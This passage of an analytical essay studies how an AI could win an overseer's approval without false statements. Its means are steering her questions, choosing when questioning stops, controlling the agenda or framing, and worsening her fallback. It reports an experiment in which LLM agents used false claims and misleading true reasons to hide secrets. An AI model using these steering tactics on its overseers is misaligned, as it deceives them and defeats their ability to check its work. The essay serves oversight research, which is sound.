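| Rule | Reservoir passage, to hide a known fault | Reservoir passage, out of habit | Bronston's answer |
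|---|---|---|---|
| No false statement | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| No intention to cause a false belief | Forbidden only if the AI needed her to believe something false | Allowed | Forbidden |
| No loss of accuracy on the questions asked | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| No loss on the questions that matter to the decision | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

### What OpenAI asks of its models

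Developers' written rules can go beyond a ban on false statements. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an OpenAI post about an earlier edition, says models should help users make their own best decisions, which includes avoiding "steering users with an agenda". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reads this rule broadly, as prohibiting a model from steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting key perspectives.

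If the engineer's AI chose the reservoir to get her approval, it had an agenda, and this wording covers that case. The wording fits less well if the AI merely had a habit of talking about savings, even if training produced that habit because overseers approved more work when they heard about savings.

It is also unclear what would count as a key perspective at the water utility. In Maginative's example, climate policy, a model should give both the economic and the environmental arguments. Most readers know both sides exist, and a grader can check that an answer includes them. But an answer about cost that leaves out the alarm logic hasn't omitted a perspective on cost. Like the engineer, a grader reading it would have no reason to think of alarms.

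Maginative also reports that developers can set a model's style, content preferences and role, but can't have it pose as neutral while it secretly promotes an agenda, and that OpenAI may cut off those who break its policies. A contractor who told the AI to keep engineers talking about savings would presumably break this rule. Because the instruction would be in writing, the violation would be much easier to prove than a habit.

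The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treats misaligned goals as one of three broad kinds of risk. For example, an assistant might misunderstand a request to clean up the desktop, pursue the wrong objective and delete every file. The document's remedy is that the assistant should follow the chain of command, OpenAI's ranking of instructions from the company, developers and users. This is sensible for deleted files but does little about steering, because the AI at the water utility followed every instruction it received and answered all four of the engineer's questions. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that model behaviour alone can't mitigate every risk.

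### An experiment with agents that had something to hide

Taraz and colleagues tested how a model behaves when it has something to hide and an honest-sounding alternative to lying. They simulated a company's Slack workspace in which four employees had left their AI agents to agree on who would do which of two tasks. One of two data scientists, Alice and Carol, had to work with an engineer, Bob. Both had told friends in private messages that they refused to work with him because he had repeatedly harassed them. Their agents could read these messages and had instructions not to reveal anything private. The agent of a manager, Dan, kept asking anyone who declined a task what the actual obstacle was.

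An agent in this position could give a false or misleading reason, reveal the secret, refuse to explain, or give in and let its employee work with Bob. The main experiment used seven open-weight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen families and produced 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Among those 135, 41 made false claims, such as that Alice was well suited to a task for which she had privately called herself "substantially underprepared". Another 66 misdirected by offering a true consideration as if it were the real reason. The remaining 28 did neither.

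Taraz and colleagues then repeated the experiment with five of the models and a Dan who didn't press anyone for reasons:

| Share of 100 agents that ... | Dan presses for reasons | Dan doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| made a false claim | 30% | 13% |
| misdirected | 41% | 52% |
| did not deceive | 24% | 26% |
| revealed the wish to avoid Bob | 34% | 18% |

The share of agents that didn't deceive hardly changed, but false claims fell by more than half and misdirection rose. Someone who enforced only the rule against false statements would have recorded a large improvement. The comparison also gives some support to Burger's faith in persistent questioning. When Dan pressed, nearly twice as many agents revealed the secret, and more of the others made false claims, which a questioner can check. But Dan pressed because the agents had visibly avoided his question, and the engineer, who got an answer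 each time, had no such reason to press.

These agents were addressing other AI agents, not a human overseer, and models may well treat people differently, so the percentages don't measure how often an AI would mislead an engineer. When the agents reported back to the simulated employees they worked for, they were usually candid about what they had revealed. In a sample of 38 agents that had given the secret away, only about five played it down. The experiment also used a single scenario, and the two agents in each run influenced each other. Misdirection here meant creating a false belief about the agent's reasons, which the rule against intending a false belief would forbid, and nobody in the experiment was trying to change which questions Dan asked.

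Telling the agents not to lie made little difference to how often they deceived. In a version with stricter confidentiality instructions, the researchers added a sentence telling each agent never to lie on its employee's behalf. With that sentence, 28 of 100 agents made false claims and 38 used misdirection, compared with 30 and 34 without it. The agents' written reasoning did change. With the sentence, 12 of the 28 agents that made false claims had first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false, compared with 21 of the 30 without it.

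Another version gave Alice's agent an excuse. A colleague called George asked for an hour of Alice's time at four o'clock, the only hour Bob had free for a first meeting. In 28 of 70 runs, the agent explicitly gave the clash as a reason for not taking the task with Bob. To see whether the clash was a real obstacle, the researchers ran the same situation with an Alice who didn't mind Bob. In 58 of these 62 runs, her agent asked George to choose another time or turned him down.

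The researchers had another model read the reasoning behind 14 runs in which an open-weight agent had used the excuse and presented the hour as fixed. In all 14, the agent identified Bob as the real reason and gave the clash instead. In 13, it refused to invent a reason but considered it honest to give a true one chosen to mislead. One agent wrote that a "true-but-incomplete reason is acceptable and standard".

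## How much can be gained by influencing which test is run

The agents in that experiment misled others about something they knew. An AI that knows no more than its overseer can also gain by influencing her questions, because some questions are more likely than others to lead to approval. Economists can calculate this gain with a theory called Bayesian persuasion. In it, a sender chooses how to investigate something and reports the result truthfully, and a receiver then decides what to do. The receiver is Bayesian, meaning she revises her beliefs exactly as the laws of probability require.

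### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates the idea with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The law requires him to report everything his investigation finds, but he chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness.

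If the prosecutor chose a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30% of the time. He does better with one that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that an incriminating result is right only half the time, but that is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts 60 people even though she understands how he designed the investigation and why.

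Evidence that sometimes makes the judge more suspicious must at other times make her less suspicious. The prosecutor still gains overall, because the judge would have acquitted at a 30% chance of guilt anyway, so he loses nothing when her estimate falls to zero. The investigation is worthless to the judge, since she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, as often as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

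People seem to behave roughly like this in the laboratory. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) reports strong support for the theory when there is a single sender. The senders chose noisy tests, and the receivers acted on the results.

### Plans that are probably safe

Suppose that 60% of plans like the one at the water utility are safe, and that the engineer approves a plan if she is at least 80% sure it is safe. The AI gains from approval but doesn't know whether this plan is safe. The engineer has time for one question. She could ask what happens when the software replays last winter's worst storm, with several alarms arriving at once, and she would learn for certain whether the plan is safe. Or she could ask whether the software passed its acceptance test, which sends one alarm at a time. Safe plans always pass this test, and unsafe plans pass it 37.5% of the time.

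If she asks about the storm, she approves 60 plans out of 100, all of them safe. If she asks about the acceptance test, the 60 safe plans pass and so do 15 of the 40 unsafe ones. After hearing that a plan has passed, she should therefore believe that it is safe with a probability of

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375) = 0.6 / 0.75 = 80%

This is just enough for approval, so she approves 75 plans, a fifth of which are unsafe. An AI that steers her from the storm test to the acceptance test raises its approval rate by 15 percentage points. Everything it tells her is true, and her beliefs are calibrated, since exactly 80% of the plans she is 80% sure of are safe.

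Her questioning now gains her nothing. If she approves a plan only when she is at least 80% sure it is safe, she must think that approving an unsafe plan does four times as much harm as approving a safe one does good. The 60 safe plans gain her 60 units and the 15 unsafe ones lose her 15 × 4 = 60, so she does no better than if she had refused all 100. If she had asked about the storm, she would have had a net gain of 60 units.

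The AI can gain only a limited amount this way. A Bayesian overseer's beliefs after the answer must average out to her belief before it, which here is 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility and prove that it is the only restriction on the beliefs a sender can bring about. If she approves a share *q* of the plans and is at least 80% sure each time, then 0.8 × *q* can't exceed 0.6, so *q* can't exceed 75%. The same limit applies to any series of truthful answers, however the AI arranges them. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other way of communicating with a rational receiver could gain the sender more.

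The limit falls quickly as the overseer becomes stricter:

| How sure she must be | Most plans she will approve, out of 100 | Unsafe plans among them |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86 | 26 |
| 80% | 75 | 15 |
| 90% | 67 | 7 |
| 95% | 63 | 3 |
| 99% | 61 | 1 |

At every level, the engineer can still approve the 60 safe plans, because greater strictness gives the AI a reason to lead her to a better question. If she insisted on being 95% sure, her questioning would be worth about 47 of a possible 60 units. But she would have to hold to that standard when she was 85% sure and tempted to sign.

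It also helps the engineer if the AI doesn't know her standard. Robertson finds that the prosecutor can still gain when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, but only if he doesn't underestimate how averse she is. At the water utility, an AI that aimed for 80% when the engineer secretly required 85% would get nothing approved. An AI unsure of her standard would do better to aim high, by leading her to a more informative question.

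Two of the assumptions here may not hold in a real conversation. First, the prosecutor picks the investigation outright, whereas an AI only influences what the engineer asks. If it could switch her from the storm to the acceptance test in 40% of conversations, its gain would fall from 15 points to six. The second assumption, that she knows exactly how many unsafe plans pass the acceptance test, works in her favour, and the 75% limit depends on it. If every unsafe plan passed but she still thought that only 37.5% did, she would approve all 100.

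### When the AI already knows

Now suppose the AI does know whether the plan is safe. It leads the engineer to ask about the storm if the plan is safe and about the acceptance test if it is unsafe. A naive overseer evaluates the acceptance test as before and is 80% sure that any plan that passes is safe. But none of those plans is safe, because the AI brings up the acceptance test only when the plan is unsafe. An overseer who knows the AI's policy rejects the plan as soon as she finds herself asking about the acceptance test.

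With the naive overseer, the AI again gets 75 approvals, for 60 safe plans that survived the storm and 15 unsafe ones that passed the acceptance test. So the two policies do equal damage, but only the second gives her miscalibrated beliefs. On average she is 96% sure that each plan she approves is safe, but only 80% of them are.

A rule against causing false beliefs could therefore forbid the second policy, though an enforcer would again have to compare many conversations to find a violation. The rule would not forbid an AI from leading everyone to the acceptance test regardless of what it knows. That AI is much like the prosecutor, who has to choose his investigation before he learns the facts. A model could easily end up behaving this way, because training can fix its conversational habits before it sees any particular plan. A developer who penalized false beliefs during training might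 even cause this behavior by teaching the model to treat safe and unsafe plans alike. The overseer's beliefs would then be calibrated, but she would still approve 15 unsafe plans out of 100.

### Stopping at the right moment

An AI can also reach 75% without weak questions if it can influence when the engineer stops asking. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005), an early version of their 2007 article "Influence Through Ignorance", studies a leader who can produce evidence at no cost. Everyone sees each piece as it arrives, and the leader then decides whether to produce more. Once he stops, someone else makes the decision. For example, the chair of a hiring committee might want to appoint a candidate regardless of quality. He asks for another reference letter while the committee has doubts, and calls a vote once the letters have convinced it.

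Brocas and Carrillo work out how often this succeeds. If the committee starts with belief *p*, and the chair stops as soon as its belief reaches either a high value *H* or a low value *L*, the probability of reaching the high one first is

(*p* − *L*) / (*H* − *L*)

The AI wants the engineer to stop at 80%. It gains nothing if she stops below that, so it keeps her asking until she is either 80% sure of the plan or practically certain that it is unsafe. With *L* at practically zero, the probability is (0.6 − 0) / (0.8 − 0) = 75%. Another of their formulas gives the probability that an unsafe plan gets approved:

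*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *H*) / *H* = 0.6 / 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.375

These figures are the same as for the acceptance test, though here every question might be a good one. As long as each answer moves her belief only a little, the quality of the evidence affects how soon she reaches 80%, but not how often she does.

In conversation, this would look helpful. When the engineer is 65% sure, the AI mentions a load test she may want to hear about. When she reaches 80%, it gives an answer that sounds final, and she treats safety as settled. If she had arrived 85% sure because the contractor has a good reputation, the AI would do best if she asked nothing, because she would then approve all 100 such plans, including 15 unsafe ones.

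If the AI knows no more than the overseer does, she can't learn anything from its letting the questions end. Brocas and Carrillo consider this the main difference between refusing to share evidence, which suggests that the evidence is bad, and refusing to collect it. *Too much information (2008)*, a news report on their work, gives the example of a drug company that has to publish all its studies. If the early trials find no short-term side effects, the company may decide not to run follow-up trials before releasing the drug.

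The overseer is better protected if she can check for herself, even for a fee. Suppose that after talking to the AI, the engineer could pay a specialist 0.2 to find out for certain whether the plan is safe. Approving a safe plan gains her 1, and approving an unsafe one loses her 4. When she is 80% sure the plan is safe, her expected loss from approving an unsafe plan is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is more than the fee, so she calls the specialist. She would skip the call only if the risk were at most 5%, since 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The AI therefore has to keep her asking questions until she is 95% sure, which happens 0.6 / 0.95 = 63% of the time. Its gain falls from 15 points to about three, even though she never calls the specialist.

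Brocas and Carrillo similarly prove that the leader loses his whole advantage only if checking is free. According to USC, their university, they also found that competition between sources of information reduces the effect and can eliminate it.

### Treating silence as bad news

A well-known result in economics, called unravelling, suggests that a sceptical overseer has little to fear from an AI that knows about a fault. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) illustrates it with restaurants that hygiene inspectors grade from A to F. A restaurant with an A puts the grade in its window. Customers who see no grade conclude that it must be B or worse, so restaurants with a B display theirs too, to avoid being taken for a C. The same reasoning applies to each lower grade, until only restaurants with an F might hide theirs, and customers can guess what it is.

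*From Design to Disclosure (2024)* traces the result to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published separately in 1981. Milgrom and Roberts later proved a version with a seller who may be vague about a product's quality but can't lie. For instance, he can certify that it is between mediocre and excellent. The buyer assumes the lowest quality consistent with the certificate, so the seller gains nothing by being vague.

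The engineer can use the same reasoning if she knows that the AI knows whether its plan is safe. An AI with a safe plan loses nothing when she asks about the storm, so if the AI leads her to the acceptance test instead, she can infer that the plan is unsafe and reject it. An AI with a safe plan then has a strong reason to bring up the storm, and an AI that leads everybody to the acceptance test no longer gets any plans approved. The approval rate falls from 75% back to 60%.

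Unravelling requires a lot of the overseer. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, assume that she is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and about what the other party wants. It isn't clear how sophisticated people are. Li and Schipper (2020), in *Strategic reasoning in persuasion games*, observed fairly high levels of reasoning among their participants, but in theory unravelling takes more steps of reasoning when there are more levels of quality. Halpern and Piermont cite several experiments in which people reasoned poorly about events that might have happened but didn't. An overseer has to reason about such events when she asks herself what the AI would have mentioned if its plan were better.

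She also has to know that the AI has the information. *Disclosure models* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture notes on financial reporting, explains that managers can withhold news that is bad enough when investors think a silent manager may have no news. Suppose the engineer is 90% sure that the alarms work and thinks there is an even chance that the AI has checked them. Out of 100 such cases, the AI has checked 50, and it reports the 45 in which the alarms work. It is silent in the other 55, which are the five in which it found a fault and the 50 it didn't check. The alarms work in 45 of those 55 cases, or 82%. The engineer is right to be more worried than before, but she still approves.

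If listening to the AI takes up the overseer's time, its silence is ambiguous for another reason. Covering all twenty topics would take her whole afternoon, so an AI that doesn't mention the alarms may only be keeping its answer short.

The sender must also want the receiver to know the truth when the news is good, which is not always the case. *From Design to Disclosure* describes a buyer who can reveal how much a product is worth to her before the seller names a price. If it is worth a lot to her, she won't want to prove it. Under fairly general conditions, disclosure in such settings can achieve approximately anything a sender could have achieved by designing the information in advance. An AI that wants approval is more like a restaurant with an A, since it would be happy to prove that its plan is safe.

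Even a perfect sceptic can draw conclusions only about information that someone has. Brocas and Carrillo consider a prosecutor who first questions his own witness in private and then decides what to ask in front of the jury. If the jury can verify what he presents and assumes the worst about what he leaves out, he has to reveal everything he learned, but he still gains by choosing when to stop the private questioning. An engineer who treats an AI's silence as bad news can therefore force it to disclose the faults it knows about, but not the result of a storm replay that nobody has run.

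Other economists have studied senders who run tests in secret and show only some of the results. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment (2025)* identifies a simple condition under which such a sender can do just as well as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, even though the receiver knows that some results may be hidden. Fudenberg and Pei (2026) find that a sender who first commits to one public test, and may then run more in private, can't get the full gain if two conditions hold: the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, and showing selected results could still help the sender after the public test. The second condition doesn't hold in the water utility example. Only unsafe plans fail the acceptance test, so no further result could rescue a failed plan.

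### Questions the overseer doesn't know exist

As Halpern and Piermont point out, the customer who sees no grade in the window can be suspicious only if she knows that inspectors give grades. Likewise, an overseer can conclude nothing from a missing answer if the question has never occurred to her, which is different from being unsure of the answer. A later section covers the psychological reasons why a question might never occur to her.

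In *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021) describe a seller whose product is of high or low quality and may have a special feature, which makes a high-quality product better and a low-quality one worse. The buyer knows that quality can vary but has never thought of the feature, and unless she is told about it, she values the product as if it didn't have it. If the product is high-quality and has the feature, the seller tells her about the feature, and she buys more. If the product is low-quality and has the feature, he doesn't mention the feature. He still has to reveal the low quality, because she is sceptical about quality, but she doesn't notice that he has left anything out and buys more than she would if she knew about the feature.

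At the water utility, the engineer may be suspicious if the AI avoids talking about cost overruns, because she knows that projects have them. But if it has never occurred to her that software might discard an alarm, she won't notice that the AI hasn't mentioned discarded alarms. She may also get a distorted impression from the new topics she does hear about, since these will tend to be the ones with good news. An AI that wants approval has a reason to bring up an unfamiliar safety standard only when the software meets it.

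Bayesian persuasion itself also has this limitation, because it assumes that the receiver can list everything that might be true. *Bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that nobody could write such a list in most real cases. The 75% limit applies to an overseer who knows all the possibilities.

The engineer can partly protect herself by allowing for faults she can't name. In Halpern and Piermont's model, people can believe they are unaware of something without being able to say what it is. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious, unfamiliar fault, she has to be about 89% sure of everything else to be 80% sure of the plan. This makes her more careful, but it doesn't lead her to ask about the alarms.

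Li and Schipper (2017), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested the prediction on 378 people in a laboratory. Participants played fifteen rounds of a market game in which a seller knew whether a product's quality was 2 or 3 and could be vague about it but couldn't lie. In the sixteenth round, the product could also have a feature that made it worse when its quality was 2. In some sessions both players learned about the feature, and in others only the seller did. When the quality was 2 and the product had the feature, a buyer earned the most, $14, by buying one unit. If she knew only that the quality was 2, she would buy two units and earn $8, while the seller's income would double from $4 to $8.

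The worst combination came up for 58 pairs. When both players knew about the feature, the truth came out and the buyer acted on it in 15 of 35 cases. When only the seller knew at first, this happened in 5 of 23. The difference is in the predicted direction but could well be chance (p = 0.08, one-sided). Even when both players knew about the feature, unravelling failed more often than it succeeded, although the theory predicts that it always succeeds.

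A later version of the study, *Disclosure under Unawareness (2025)*, again finds results that fit the theory, but for a different reason. The theory assumes that sellers keep quiet about the feature to protect their sales. Li and Schipper report that the results instead came from sellers naively mentioning the feature and buyers then becoming confused. An AI that honestly told the engineer about discarded alarms might confuse her too. If she had never thought about such a fault and had only a few minutes left, she might not know what to do with the information.

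## Agenda control in politics and what carries over to one overseer

In persuasion theory, a sender gains by changing what the receiver learns. An agenda setter, such as a committee chair, decides which options or propositions a group votes on and in what order. He can sometimes get the decision he wants even when every member already knows all the facts and nobody changes their mind. An AI that influences its overseer's questions resembles an agenda setter, but many of the results about agenda setters depend on disagreement between voters, and an engineer who oversees an AI alone has no other voters to disagree with.

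Some utilities would leave the decision to a panel instead of an engineer. Suppose a second utility has a review board of three people who decide by majority vote.

### A flying club chooses its planes

The political result closest to question steering comes from a large flying club that had to decide which aircraft to own. Charles Plott and Michael Levine were members, and they describe the decision in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those that remained. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

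Nobody can vote on a few hundred fleets one by one in an evening, so the agenda was a series of questions. Each question divided the remaining fleets into groups, and the members chose between them. Levine and Plott (1975) claim in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* that these groupings strongly influence what a club chooses, and that the influence is regular enough to describe with a mathematical model.

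An invented club with nine members and three possible fleets is enough to see how this works:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All small planes | Mixed | All large planes |
| 3 | All large planes | Mixed | All small planes |
| 2 | Mixed | All large planes | All small planes |

Suppose the club first votes on whether to buy any large planes. Five members say yes, and the mixed fleet then beats the all-large one by six votes to three. Now suppose the club first votes on whether all the planes should be the same size. This sounds like a question about convenient maintenance, and seven members say yes because their favourite fleet has only one size. The large planes then beat the small ones by five votes to four, so the club buys only large planes even though six of its nine members preferred the mixed fleet to that.

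In this example, each member picks the group that contains their favourite. If the four who like small planes foresaw that the first vote would leave them with large planes, their last choice, they would vote for the mixed fleet instead.

The real club chose the kind of fleet Levine and Plott had hoped for, but one meeting can't show that the agenda was the cause. They also ran several series of laboratory experiments, and concluded that, within some range of circumstances, a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They didn't yet know how wide that range was or exactly what the influence depended on.

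A person buying planes for herself would be safe from this if she knew which fleet she liked best and which fleets each answer ruled out. If she prefers the mixed fleet, she says no when asked whether the planes should all be the same size, and she gets the mixed fleet whichever question comes first. The engineer at the water utility may lack this knowledge. If the AI truthfully tells her that a single type of pump controller is easier to maintain, she may agree without noticing that she has ruled out the version of the software that suits her oldest pumps.

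### Leading a board in circles

A chair who can hold several votes in a row can do more. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give an example with four policies that fits the review board well. Suppose the board is choosing between four versions of the software, called W, X, Y and Z, and that Z is already running. The chair has no vote, but he decides what the three members vote on. He likes W best, then X, then Y, and he likes Z least. The members rank the versions like this:

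| Member | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Z | W | X | Y |
| Second | X | Y | Z | W |
| Third | Y | Z | W | X |

The chair proposes replacing Z with Y, and the second and third members vote for it. He then proposes X, which wins with the votes of the first and second members. Finally he proposes W, which wins with the votes of the first and third. A majority supported every step, yet the board has moved from Z to W, which all three members like less than Z.

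This is possible because the majority's preferences are circular. Y beats Z, X beats Y, W beats X, and Z beats W. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that such circles are normal when options differ in two or more respects, such as cost and reliability. For nearly any pattern of preferences, a chain of majority votes then leads from any option to any other, so a chair who can hold enough votes can lead the group to almost any option. McKelvey assumed that people vote on each proposal as if it were the last.

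The engineer replaces the current version only with one she likes better. If her preferences are consistent, a series of replacements can't lead her back to the version she started with or to one she likes less.

Her preferences may not be consistent, though. Suppose she judges software on cost, reliability and ease of use, and prefers whichever of two versions is better on at least two of them. If the three rows of the table are these criteria instead of three people, her preferences run in the same circle. An AI could then take her from Z to W with three fair comparisons. She would notice as soon as she compared W with Z directly, which is easy if she remembers to do it.

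### Voters who look ahead

The members of the board might protect themselves by thinking about where each vote will lead. Ali and colleagues describe a 1984 result by Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast, who assumed that the chair has to announce all his proposals in advance and that the members vote with the final outcome in mind. Under these assumptions, the chair in the example can no longer get W, and the best he can do is get X by proposing X first and Y second. A majority prefers Z to X, but the members know that if they reject X, Y will beat Z in the second vote, and a majority prefers X to Y.

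How well such foresight protects voters depends on how the chair arranges the votes. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that earlier theory had considered only one type of agenda, and that many agendas in Congress are of other types. Once those types are included, agendas have more influence, even on strategic voters.

Ali and colleagues drop a different assumption and let the chair wait for the result of one vote before choosing the next proposal, as real chairs usually can. With three rounds of voting, the chair gets W again, even though all the members look ahead and he can't commit himself to anything.

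To see why, we can start from the last round. The chair will propose the version he likes best among those that would beat the current one. He would replace Z with Y, Y with X, and X with W. In the first round, he proposes Y. If the members turn it down, they still have Z with two rounds to go, and they will end up with X. If they accept Y, they will end up with W. The first and third members prefer W to X, so they vote for Y. Both can see that they will end up with something they like less than Z, but they have no way to keep Z.

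Given enough rounds, the chair always gets his favourite if, for every other option, he and a majority both prefer some alternative. Ali and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient, and that it almost always holds when options differ in at least three respects. They also find that the chair's power depends heavily on there being a deadline. In earlier studies, groups that could reopen a decision indefinitely kept that power within narrow limits, so a chair without a deadline has a reason to invent one.

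A conversation with an AI resembles these real-time votes more than a printed agenda, because the AI composes each answer after hearing the question. But the condition fails for one consistent overseer, unless she and the AI have the same favourite, because nobody can offer her anything she prefers to her own first choice. This is not reassuring, however, because she can't count on anyone offering her that first choice.

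### The only proposal on the table

A proposer can influence the outcome even when the group isn't divided, if he is the only one who can make proposals. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) model a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget. Voters can only accept his proposal or reject it, and if they reject it, they get a budget fixed by law. They can't hold out for the amount they want, because he never has to propose it.

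Suppose that the AI at the water utility earns a reward for automating valves. The engineer would like the software to control 50 of the plant's 100 valves, and it now controls 20. She dislikes having too many automatic valves as much as having too few. The present arrangement is 30 valves away from her ideal, so she will accept any proposal that is no further away than that:

|*x* − 50| ≤ |20 − 50| = 30

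The AI can therefore propose 80. (Like Romer and Rosenthal, we assume that she says yes when she is indifferent.) The outcome depends heavily on what happens if she refuses:

| Automatic valves if she refuses | Most she will accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 |

The worse the overseer's fallback, the more the AI can get. Romer and Rosenthal conclude from the same reasoning that most voters may be better off if a school superintendent can raise some tax money without asking them. If he needs their approval for every cent, rejecting his budget means having no schools, so they will approve almost anything.

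Oregon's school districts offered a way to test the theory. A district needed voters' approval only for spending above a legal limit, which started from a figure related to its 1916 spending and grew by 6% a year, reaching about 37 times its starting value by 1978. The starting values varied widely between districts, and superintendents could not change them. If the theory is right, then among districts whose voters want the same schools and whose limits are below what those voters want, the districts with lower limits should end up with bigger budgets.

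All of this works with a single voter who has consistent preferences and no false beliefs. Knowing exactly what the AI is doing doesn't help the engineer. Refusing and waiting for a better offer doesn't help her either, if she has to decide by five o'clock and the AI can propose 80 again at ten to five.

The AI does need to know her preferences. If she would like 45 valves, she will reject a proposal of 80 and keep her fallback of 20, which is closer to what she wants. The AI also gains when her fallback looks worse. Suppose it truthfully tells her that the old software will lose its maker's support next year. A good adviser would tell her this because she needs to know it, but the news may also lead her to accept more valves than she would have before.

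Unlike the Oregon voters, the overseer can correct a proposal, so she could change 80 valves to 50 and sign. To do that, she has to know that a 50-valve version is feasible, which an honest AI would tell her if she asked. So the AI gains if she spends her four questions on the details of the 80-valve version and never asks what else it could have proposed.

### The same opinions, opposite decisions

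A board can also reach opposite decisions without choosing between versions at all. Suppose that it may approve software only if the alarm logic is sound and the operators can run the plant by hand when the software fails. The members have already made up their minds:

| Member | Alarm logic sound? | Manual operation works? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
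| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the chair asks about the two requirements, each passes by two votes to one, and the board's rule then requires it to approve the software. If he instead asks whether to approve the software, the board refuses by two votes to one. Each member is consistent and honestly answers whichever question the chair asks.

Dietrich and List (2005), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, describe the same situation in a university committee that may give a lecturer a permanent post only if she is good at both teaching and research. They call the two procedures premise-based and conclusion-based voting. An AI advising the board could steer it towards premise-based voting without saying anything false. If asked how the software works, it might explain the alarms and then manual operation. The board could easily vote on each point in that order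 and find that it has approved the software.

That wouldn't necessarily be a bad thing. Suppose each member judges each requirement correctly 80% of the time, independently of everyone else. The probability that at least two of the three are right about a requirement is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If the software meets both requirements, a board that votes on each requirement separately approves it 0.896² = 80% of the time. If the board votes directly on approval instead, each member votes yes only after finding both requirements met, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, and a majority votes yes 70% of the time. If the software fails one of the two requirements, the board approves it 9% of the time when voting on each requirement separately and 7% when voting directly on approval.

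An AI that wants approval should therefore prefer separate votes, whether or not the software is sound. The choice matters less to the board. If half of all software is sound and half fails one requirement, and the harm of approving faulty software is four times the benefit of approving sound software, the two procedures are equally good for the board.

The members can defend themselves by lying. Suppose the third member cares only about the final decision. If she votes against manual operation, although she thinks it works, the requirement fails two to one and the board refuses the software. Dietrich and List show that if all the members care only about the outcome, both procedures lead to the same decision in equilibrium. But the minutes would then record that most of the board doubts manual operation, when most members think it works, and the utility might spend money fixing the wrong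 thing.

### Replacing one question with two others

The trick doesn't depend on the approval rule. In *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, Dietrich (2016) imagines a central bank whose chair wants its three-member board to conclude that prices will rise. The chair knows that two members disagree, so he replaces that proposition on the agenda with two others, that the economy will grow and that growth would make prices rise.

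The first member accepts both propositions. The second thinks that growth would raise prices but doesn't expect any, and the third expects growth but doesn't think it would raise prices. So each proposition gets two votes out of three, and together they imply that prices will rise. Dietrich leaves the chair's motive open. The chair may want higher interest rates, or he may sincerely believe inflation is coming and want the board to get it right.

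Dietrich also proves that voting procedures can almost never avoid this kind of problem. Two conditions would help to prevent it. The group's verdict on a proposition should depend only on the members' opinions of that proposition, and the group should never contradict anything that all its members accept, even if only by implication. If the group must always reach complete and consistent verdicts, then for almost any set of propositions the only procedure that meets both conditions is to adopt the same member's opinions every time.

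Full protection would require the board to hand its decision to one person, as the first utility has done with its engineer. The exceptions are very short agendas and propositions that form a scale, such as whether alarms fail less than once a year, once a month or once a week.

### The order of questions in one mind

Even one person can reach opposite conclusions by considering the same questions in a different order. Suppose someone asked the engineer for her first reaction to each of these statements on its own:

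- Any software that passes the acceptance test is safe to run.
- This software passed the acceptance test.
- This software is safe to run.

She might agree with the first two and disagree with the third, because she remembers last winter's storm. These reactions contradict one another, but she may not notice unless she considers all three together. If she accepts the first two before considering the third, she has to conclude that the software is safe. If she starts with the third, she decides that the software isn't safe, and when she then agrees that it passed the test, she has to conclude that the test isn't good enough.

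*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) studies decisions of this kind, in which people settle one proposition at a time and earlier decisions constrain later ones. For example, a government that first promises low taxes will have to reject spending it would have approved if it had considered that first. List proves that different orders can lead to contradictory conclusions only if the decider's initial views are inconsistent, as the engineer's are. A group such as the review board can have inconsistent views even when each member's views are consistent.

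A milder version can affect an engineer who doesn't contradict herself but hasn't thought everything through. Suppose she has no opinion about whether the software is safe. If she considers that question first, she leaves it open, and she may later accept the other two statements without going back to it. If she had considered those two statements first, she would have concluded that the software is safe.

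Psychologists have long known that people may choose differently when the same choice is worded differently. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) explains these framing effects in the same way. The wording influences the order in which a person considers the relevant propositions, and that order changes her decision if her initial views contain a hidden inconsistency. The engineer could therefore decide differently depending on whether the AI starts its account of the software with the acceptance test or with the storm, even if the account covers both.

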